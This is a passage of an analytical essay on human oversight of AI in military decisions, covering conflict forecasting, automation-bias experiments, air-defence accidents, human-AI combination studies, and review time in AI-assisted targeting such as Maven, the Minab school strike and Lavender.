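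New wars are harder to predict than continuing violence. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (2022), by Samuel Bazzi and colleagues, used two decades of unusually detailed local data from Colombia and Indonesia to predict violence a year ahead. The models reliably identified places that were violent year after year, but they were poor at predicting new outbreaks and escalations, even with hundreds of risk factors. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting war in a previously peaceful country the "hard problem" of forecasting. They found that newspaper articles help with it, and calculated that even forecasts with many false alarms could justify early efforts at prevention, because a war does so much more harm than an unnecessary diplomatic mission (in terms of the action threshold, M is far larger than H).

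New wars are hard to predict partly because they are rare. A continuing war also has a recent record of deaths and armies already in the field, while a new war may depend on a decision that a few leaders have yet to make. The political scientist Erik Gartzke gave a deeper reason in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999). If both governments could see who would win and what each side would lose, they could usually agree on a settlement and avoid fighting. Wars therefore tend to start when the two sides lack information about each other, and an outside forecaster probably lacks it too. This argument applies less when one side wants war for its own sake, or when neither side trusts the other to keep a settlement.

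### People face the same uncertainty

If nobody can predict whether a brigade will counterattack, we have as much reason to doubt a general's hunch as a program's prediction. Hunter, Bowen and Johnson show at most that machines will often be wrong. To justify preferring human judgement, they would also need evidence that people are wrong less often.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored about 28,000 predictions by 284 experts on politics and economics, and found that simple statistical extrapolations did better than the experts. Skill in abduction doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. In the autumn of 1973, Israeli intelligence watched Egyptian forces gather along the Suez Canal and explained it as an exercise, but Egypt attacked on 6 October. The analysts were experienced and had a great deal of context for reasoning about a new situation,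 but they believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel.

People predict better than a model when they have evidence that it lacks. In the winter of 2021–22 American intelligence agencies warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, while many other experts doubted it. The agencies had information about Russia's plans, which a model could not have learned from data on earlier wars. But they also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days, because they could not tell from Russia's plans how well the two armies would fight.

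## Does a human check improve on the prediction alone?

Armed forces usually guard against wrong predictions by having a person check them before anyone acts. But the checker can approve a wrong prediction or overturn a right one. Checking improves accuracy only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce, which depends partly on how accurate the predictions are.

### What a check has to achieve

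Suppose a machine chooses between two answers and is right with probability A. A person reviews each answer and overturns a share c of the wrong ones (mistakes caught) and a share s of the right ones (answers spoiled). With only two possible answers, overturning a wrong one makes it right. The person and machine together are then right with probability

A × (1 − s) + (1 − A) × c

This is higher than A when (1 − A) × c is greater than A × s, so the check helps when

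**c ÷ s > A ÷ (1 − A)**

If the machine is 90% accurate, a human check improves accuracy only if the person is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At 99% accuracy, the person must be more than 99 times as likely. A check that improves a poor system can therefore make a good one worse, even if the person is just as careful with both.

For the launcher detector, the ratio depends on which outputs the officer reviews:

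| Outputs under review | Right | Wrong | c ÷ s must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 140 flags | 45 | 95 | 0.47 |
| All 1,000 vehicles | 900 | 100 | 9 |
| The 860 vehicles without a flag | 855 | 5 | 171 |

Most flags are wrong, so almost any review of them reduces the number of errors. Reviewing the unflagged vehicles would probably add errors, because an officer would have to be extremely selective to find 5 launchers among them without mistaking more than 5 lorries for launchers.

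The table counts all errors equally. If missing a launcher is nine times as bad as hitting an ordinary vehicle, the ratio for the flags rises from 0.47 to about 4.3, because each launcher the officer wrongly dismisses counts for more. The value of a check therefore depends on a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, as well as on accuracy. Experiments can measure how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones.

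### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as tail shape to decide whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's.

Horowitz and Kahn gave each participant five practice rounds with feedback, then ten trials. In each trial, the participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. The participant answered, usually received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

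Horowitz and Kahn also measured each person's AI background, which combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. When the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least background switched their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, novices distrust AI, people with some background rely on it too much, and the most knowledgeable rely on it about as much as they should.

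But the curve shows how often people switched, regardless of whether the advice was right. Half the suggestions were right, so a group that switched more may have been correcting more of its own mistakes. An appendix reports how often switches led to the right answer, which is better evidence. Among people who did badly during practice, about 50% of switches were correct at the lowest levels of AI background and nearly 70% at the highest. This suggests that AI background helps people use advice well, although few participants had much of it. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

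Most participants were also poor at the task. On average they identified 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an adviser who supposedly can, so some of those who followed wrong advice were acting sensibly given what they knew.

Participants gave their own answer before they saw the suggestion, which may have reduced over-reliance. An officer using the launcher detector, however, sees the label and the image together.

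### Future officers at West Point

In May 2025 the researchers ran the same experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Its analysis of errors uses only the five easier trials, in which a careful participant could see the right answer.

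| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials in the analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice when the advice was wrong, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of those trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted rates are about twice as high because they cover only the trials with wrong advice, roughly half the total. They also account for differences in age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice score. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. This difference is probably real, because wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, and the cadets, who were better at the task, probably had more chances to be misled.

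The reason for the difference is less clear. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military training and education about AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, and the cadets were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot or seen one make things up. The researchers rightly point out that the aircraft task did not depend on knowledge of technology, but people may have become more sceptical of advice from AI in the meantime.

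The cadets also paid attention to the adviser's credentials. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. The researchers treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be a sensible habit with real equipment, but it could not help in the experiment, where "well-tested" advisers were wrong just as often. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, without explanation, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact figures.)

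The experiment did not test what happens when a system fails to raise an alert. With the launcher detector, for example, officers might overlook the 5 launchers it did not flag because the screen showed nothing unusual. Officers who resist bad advice could still miss most of what their software misses.

### What the 45% measures

The figure for algorithm aversion probably includes many people who agreed with the advice. It is therefore weak evidence that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, or that armed forces should worry more about distrust than about over-reliance.

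The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, and recorded aversion when the advice was right and the person didn't switch. The number of trials doesn't fit this description, because it is close to what we would expect if they had counted every trial with AI advice. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier trials, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice. We would therefore expect about 524 trials, and the researchers report 516. For the public, we would expect 1,560, and they report 1,592.

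The advice should have contradicted the participant's first answer in only about half of these trials. Suppose the first answer is right with probability a. The advice contradicts it if the answer is right and the advice wrong, with probability a ÷ 2, or if the answer is wrong and the advice right, with probability (1 − a) ÷ 2. These add up to one half whatever the value of a. The supplement also shows an example of advice that agrees with the first answer, in which a human analyst suggests "friendly" to someone who has already answered "friendly".

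The 45% therefore appears to include people who had already given the right answer and didn't switch because the advice agreed with it. A participant who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would score 50% for "algorithm aversion" on this measure.

We can roughly estimate how often the cadets rejected correct advice. About 258 of their 516 trials would have included correct advice, and they kept their first answer in 229 of these, so they switched in about 29. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in the practice trials, about 199 of the 258 already matched the advice. That leaves about 59 trials with a wrong first answer. The cadets corrected about half of these, so they rejected correct advice in about 30 trials, or 6% of the total.

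The same calculation for the public, using its practice score of 52%, suggests that people rejected about 300 of 380 useful corrections. The two groups could therefore differ greatly despite their nearly identical figures of 44.4% and 45.1%. But the practice rounds had no time limit and no hidden features, so first answers in the real trials may have been more or less accurate than the practice scores suggest. The true rates of aversion will remain unknown unless the researchers publish a count limited to advice that contradicted a person's first answer.

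Even a corrected count would not show why people refused to switch. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the system. Real accidents are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Patriot and the *Vincennes*

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire automatically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares them because their technology is similar but the two services trained their crews very differently.

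During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at it. The US Army had set Patriot to engage automatically by default, partly because crews have little time to react to a ballistic missile. Its training emphasised drills over judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust the system. In at least one of the incidents, a person confirmed the engagement of an aircraft that the system had misidentified.

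This trust was especially dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. If Patriot had mistaken one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so about 30% of its alarms would have been against friendly aircraft. A crew could therefore see Patriot classify almost everything correctly and still be wrong to trust an alarm.

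Trust of this kind tends to grow with a system's reliability. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This makes the break-even ratio harder to reach, because as a system improves, a person has to be more selective to improve on its predictions and may also become less attentive.

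The Patriot crews were only partly to blame. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later efforts to make operators more vigilant, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. The Defense Science Board also found fault with the displays, the software and the operating rules.

The Navy trained its Aegis crews to rely more on their own decisions. Several sailors take part in identifying each contact, and a 1991 manual warned them that some equipment might not be working properly. In July 1988, three years before that manual, an Aegis cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending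 towards them.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the system's correct output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Evidence that the system is reliable may help prevent a repetition if sailors distrust correct data. More trust won't help if they misread the display, but a clearer display might. Misreading is at least as plausible as distrust, because the ship's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller display.

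These accidents show that a human check can fail in either direction, but they don't show how often. Investigators study shootdowns in great detail, but when an operator correctly holds fire, the only record may be a line in a log.

### What hundreds of experiments found

Researchers have tested combinations of people and AI in many civilian tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

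| Performance of the combination | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

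People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how armed forces generally describe human control.

In one set of experiments from the analysis, people working with an AI did better than the AI alone at one task and worse at another. The AI was right 73% of the time both in identifying birds and in detecting fake hotel reviews. With the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so in every 100 pictures they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes. With the reviews, people were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they overturned more of the AI's correct answers than its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task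 are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

Confidence scores and explanations from the AI did not significantly improve how well people and AI performed together, so showing reviewers more about each prediction may not help them make better decisions.

The comparison with the better of the two is somewhat harsh, because researchers identified the better one after seeing the results. That makes it look better than it is, as with the best planning tool in the DASH-3 trial. A commander must usually choose before knowing which will do better. Choosing after the results probably explains some of the shortfall, but less of it where one of the two was clearly better.

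The experiments also varied greatly and mostly used civilian volunteers or professionals in ordinary conditions. If the law requires a force to keep a person in charge, it may be more useful to compare people assisted by AI with people working alone, and in that comparison the assisted people did better.

More recent research on generative AI, such as language models, has found similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated analysis, so individual errors are likely, but the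 agreement with the earlier review makes the main result more credible.

In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This result is only a correlation, and the earlier review included only three experiments of this kind, too few for a firm conclusion. Still, the newer result fits the launcher example, in which the officer examines only the vehicles that the detector flags, a better use of a person than asking for a second opinion on every vehicle.

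People may also need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 included feedback. These had somewhat better results, with an average effect of +0.12 compared with −0.17 in the others, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

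The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers, with a gain of about 0.3 in studies that gave participants feedback and a loss of about 0.3 in studies that did not. Perhaps people learn from feedback which explanations to believe, and without it find them all persuasive. No study in the review tested this by giving feedback to only some participants. If this is right, it is a problem for armed forces, which seldom get such feedback in war.

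### Combining forecasts from people and machines

In most of these experiments, a person saw the machine's answer and then decided. Another approach is to have the person and the machine forecast separately, then combine their forecasts with a formula. Berger and colleagues say it is well established that combining independent judgements this way can beat either source alone.

In 2017, IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, began a competition to test how well people and machines forecast together. One entrant, SAGE, showed people forecasts from statistical models and then combined human and machine forecasts, giving more weight to those with better records. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2023), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues reported results from 1,085 people who worked on 398 questions over eight months. The combined system was more accurate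 than people without machine forecasts, and skilled forecasters did better when they could see the models' predictions than when they saw only historical data.

In a later experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 991 people answered forecasting questions with the help of a language model. They were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, which used an older model that gave no predictions. People improved even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), the experiment does not show why. The assistant may have supplied better estimates or simply made people think longer.

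Both results mainly show that machines can help people. Now that the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, commanders also need to know whether people can still improve the machines' forecasts. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from the reverse case. It tested whether weaker language models could improve forecasts from prediction markets, groups of forecasters and statistical models. The test used 4,974 questions with known answers and measured error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

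The best language model on its own had an error about 25% higher than the existing forecasts. Combining the two, with each weighted by how useful it had been on earlier questions, still reduced the error of the existing forecasts by 3.35%. A less accurate source can therefore improve a more accurate one, although the gain was small and tended to be smaller where many people had contributed to the existing forecast.

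The language models contributed about half as much when they saw the existing forecast first, probably because a forecaster who sees another's number moves towards it and so adds less new information. Tiwari and colleagues tested only language models, but most people also move towards a number they have just seen. An officer who looks at the software's estimate before forming their own may therefore seem to confirm it while adding little.

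*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied 26 three-person teams, 14 of which could use a language model. It found that the members' abilities predicted the accuracy of the teams with a model, while the models' benchmark scores did not. With so few teams, this result is only suggestive and needs further testing. Some participants adopted the model's answer, others used it to check their own guess, and others reasoned back and forth with it. Participants chose how to use the model, so if one approach did better, that might be because better forecasters chose it.

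### When a person adds accuracy

A person can improve a prediction by adding information that the machine doesn't have. Suppose an officer reviews the 140 flags by looking at the same drone pictures. The vehicles that the detector flagged are likely to look like launchers to the officer too, so the officer might approve 40 of the 45 launchers and 80 of the 95 other vehicles. An approved vehicle then has a 33% chance (40 in 120) of being a launcher, hardly better than the original 32%.

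Suppose instead that the officer has reports from a radio listening post, which picks up a launcher's typical signals from 80% of launchers and 20% of other vehicles, regardless of how the vehicles look. The reports confirm 36 launchers and 19 other vehicles, so a confirmed vehicle has a 65% chance (36 in 55) of being a launcher. The gain comes from the second source of information, not from the officer's eyesight. However, the post misses the other 9 launchers, and the officer may wrongly dismiss them.

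People can also help without new information about a particular vehicle if they know where the detector tends to fail. An officer who knows that it confuses harvesters with launchers can distrust flags on farmland in August and accept them elsewhere. This raises c without raising s much. People need to know the specific weaknesses, because a general warning that "AI makes mistakes" would probably lead them to reject right and wrong answers alike.

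Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had both advantages on 26 September 1983, when a satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He knew the system was new and doubted its reliability. He also thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the warning. Petrov later said he had not been certain, and one success doesn't prove that people are reliable in such moments, but he had better grounds for overruling the system than general distrust.

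People can also add accuracy because they make different mistakes from the machine. This is easiest to see with numerical estimates. Suppose that software and an officer each estimate when an enemy column will reach a bridge, with no tendency to guess too early or too late. The software's typical error is 10 minutes and the officer's is 15. If the combined estimate gives weight w to the officer and 1 − w to the software, its squared error averages

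(1 − w)² × 10² + w² × 15² + 2 × w × (1 − w) × r × 10 × 15

where r is the correlation between their errors, which is high when both tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. Taking the square root gives the typical error:

| Correlation of errors | Software alone | Simple average of the two | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| 0.3 | 10 minutes | 10.2 | 9.3 |
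| 0.6 | 10 minutes | 11.2 | almost 10 |

Combining the software's estimate with the less accurate officer's makes it noticeably better if their errors are unrelated. When the errors are strongly related, the officer adds almost nothing even with the best weights, and a simple average is worse than the software alone. In general, giving the less accurate source positive weight helps only if the correlation between the errors is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which here is 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67.

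The same reasoning applies when a second machine checks the first. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading language models make highly correlated forecasts, so adding another similar model brings little improvement. The best combinations used models that were accurate but disagreed in useful ways. A staff officer who forecasts worse than either of two similar models could therefore still be a better check on one model than the other model would be, as long as the officer has other sources and has not already seen the models' answer.

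## Can people still judge at the speed of AI-assisted targeting?

An officer can improve on a detector by comparing its flags with reports from a listening post, but the comparison takes time. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, after software had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Officials say that people still made the lethal decisions. Critics doubt that people who approve targets at that pace exercise much judgement.

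### From a sensor to a commander's approval

The software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The system grew out of a team the Pentagon formed in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. According to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), the Pentagon has since decided to make it a programme of record, which normally brings long-term funding.

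Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes the version that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The work is divided roughly like this:

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Brings satellite images and other sensor data together | Choose which algorithms to apply to the data |
| Detecting | Highlights possible targets in the images | Review the highlighted images |
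| Selecting | Moves each candidate through a digital workflow | Confirm what and where it is, exclude unlawful targets, set priorities |
| Matching | Helps match weapons to targets | Assign the target to a firing unit |
| Approving | Sends the request up the chain of command | Approve or reject the strike |
| Assessing | Stores reports of the damage | Examine what the strike hit |

The launcher detector would only detect launchers. Much of Maven's benefit comes from moving information between the other steps. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to do this work in eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand (quoted in Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

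People also watch for signs that the software is getting worse. During the exercises, soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and they worked with its developers to improve it. But analysts mostly look at what the software highlights, so they may never see a target it misses.

By 2026 the software was doing more. Several people familiar with American operations told Lyngaas that tools including Anthropic's language model Claude sifted data and flagged possible targets for commanders. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The list people received therefore probably already reflected some value judgements.

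### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known estimate of how much labour Maven saves comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while more than 2,000 staff supported the 2003 cell.

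The corps was only practising, however. Its exercises progressed from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets, so they could not fully reproduce a hidden enemy or the risk to nearby civilians. Probasco relied on interviews with unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors, many of whom had helped to develop the system. She left out operational details because the system was in use, and she gives no error rate for the comparison. "Performance" may therefore mean the number of targets or the time each one took, and we can't tell whether the smaller cell chose its targets as accurately. The count of 20 also leaves out the people who kept the software working. At least 21 companies helped to develop the system, so some of the labour had moved from the headquarters to contractors.

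Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike one. Each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time if a cell of 20 made them all, or two hours if a staff of 2,000 did.

General Michael Kurilla championed Maven at the corps and later led US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. In a 2026 talk reported by Lyngaas, he recalled that the pace of operations in Afghanistan had once depended on how quickly staff could gather and analyse data. Better analysis removed that limit, and more people then had to review and approve the additional targets. Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory would predict this. It is also compatible with the corps's result, because total work can rise if the number of targets grows faster than software reduces the labour for each one. The attention each target gets then depends on how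 many reviewers the force provides.

### Dividing a staff's time among the targets

The average time available for each target is:

**review time = people × minutes each ÷ nominations**

Suppose that seven officers review the launcher detector's flags and that each has an hour. Together they have 420 minutes, or three minutes for each of the 140 flags. If more drones scan more areas like the first one and the staff stays the same size, the time falls quickly. These figures are invented:

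| Areas scanned in the hour | Flags | Time for each flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 280 | 90 seconds |
| 5 | 700 | 36 seconds |
| 10 | 1,400 | 18 seconds |

If a useful check takes three minutes, the officers can properly check only 140 of the 1,400 flags from ten areas. The other 1,260 would include about 405 launchers and 855 other vehicles. If the battery fires on every unchecked flag, it fires on all 855 other vehicles, but if it lets unchecked flags lapse, the 405 launchers survive. Someone has to set the rule for what happens when time runs out, and that rule may matter more than the checks.

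The average also hides differences between stages. Imagine a headquarters that handles 1,000 nominations in a day, with everyone on duty for 12 hours:

| Stage | People | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 40 | 29 minutes |
| Lawyers | 5 | 3.6 minutes |
| Commander | 1 | 43 seconds |

This commander has to rely on what the analysts and lawyers found. Commanders have always relied on their staffs, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But if the analysts have only repeated what was on the screen, the commander's approval adds little protection.

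### The pace of the war with Iran

According to an article in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That would be right if one person reviewed all the targets, one at a time, without a break. Twenty reviewers working in parallel around the clock would have almost 29 minutes for each target.

A force can also review its targets before the day it strikes them. If those 20 people had spent ten hours a day for ten days on the list before the war, they would have had two hours for each target. The 86 seconds is the average time between strikes, so we can't work out the review time from it.

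The pace of the strikes is fairly well established. Kurilla said that Central Command had built a system that could strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and that his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using it against Iran. In *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, officials said that much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes with Maven, compared with hours in earlier wars. They also said that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack had shortened the time for finalising targets.

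Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Officials haven't said how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took or how many nominations they rejected. The number of rejections would be especially useful to know, because if reviewers rejected none, either every nomination was sound or they hardly examined them.

### The school at Minab

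On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to KEYT. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

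The Pentagon has not published its investigation and says the work continues. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, senior officials intend to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous sources, who describe a series of smaller failures rather than one disastrous decision.

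The evidence is strongest for the role of old data. In March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017 and that the site had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

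The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a report that targeting staff used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018. Perhaps the staff's imagery was older than reported, or nobody recognised the school in it.

The software's role is less clear. The site was entered in Maven under its old military classification and was recommended as a target for the first day. Officials said that some staff relied too much on the system's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

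The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that gives a different account. Three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different software. Better training or an extra automatic check might help if staff waited for a warning that the software was never designed to give, but more warnings probably wouldn't help if staff ignored the ones they received. In both accounts, the school was already mislabelled in the database, and no AI model mistook it for a base.

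Human review was also weaker than it had been. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm prevention units by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine, and they normally included mapping the civilian surroundings. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about this target.

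An independent United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a second strike the same day. The mission's report is not binding. The American government says it does not target civilians.

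These findings don't show that a staff without AI would have spared the school. In 1999, long before systems like Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. CIA officers had the wrong address for the intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old site.

More time for each target might not have saved the school either. A reviewer could have studied the database entry for an hour without learning that its label was wrong. Checking a recent satellite picture might have revealed a playground within two minutes. Haste may still have contributed, because people under pressure tend to skip steps that seem optional, and the officials list the compressed schedule among the causes.

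### Lavender and the Gospel

The most specific claims about review time come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's record of a hearing in the US Congress, lists his article.

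According to the officers, Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, and did dozens a day. The officers said the army had authorised this use after checking a sample of several hundred cases and finding about 10% of them wrong. They also said that in the first weeks it allowed strikes on junior militants that might kill 15 or 20 civilians.

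The Israeli army rejects this description. It says that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also says that its rules require an analyst to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

The Gospel recommends buildings and other sites as targets, rather than people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a system it activated in 2021 produced 100 a day. Reporters identify that system as the Gospel. A former intelligence officer told +972 that the targeting staff worked like a factory, with no time to study a target in depth, and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. The army says the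 system only makes recommendations, which an analyst compares with their own findings.

Some of this conflict arises because one account describes the rules and the other describes practice, and both could be accurate if staff did not follow the rules. But the army and the officers also disagree about what Lavender is for, and outsiders cannot settle that without the system's logs or the sample of several hundred cases.

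If the officers are right about the 90%, nine in ten of the marked people in the sample were militants. That would be much better than the launcher detector's comparable figure of 32%. But if the rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would have been wrongly marked. A check that confirmed only the person's sex would have caught few of these mistakes.

Lack of time also doesn't obviously explain why the checks took only 20 seconds. An officer who checked 50 targets a day at that rate would have spent less than 17 minutes on them. He may have had many other duties, but his superiors could presumably have found him another hour if they had thought the checks mattered.

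### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, published in 2012 and last updated in 2023. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

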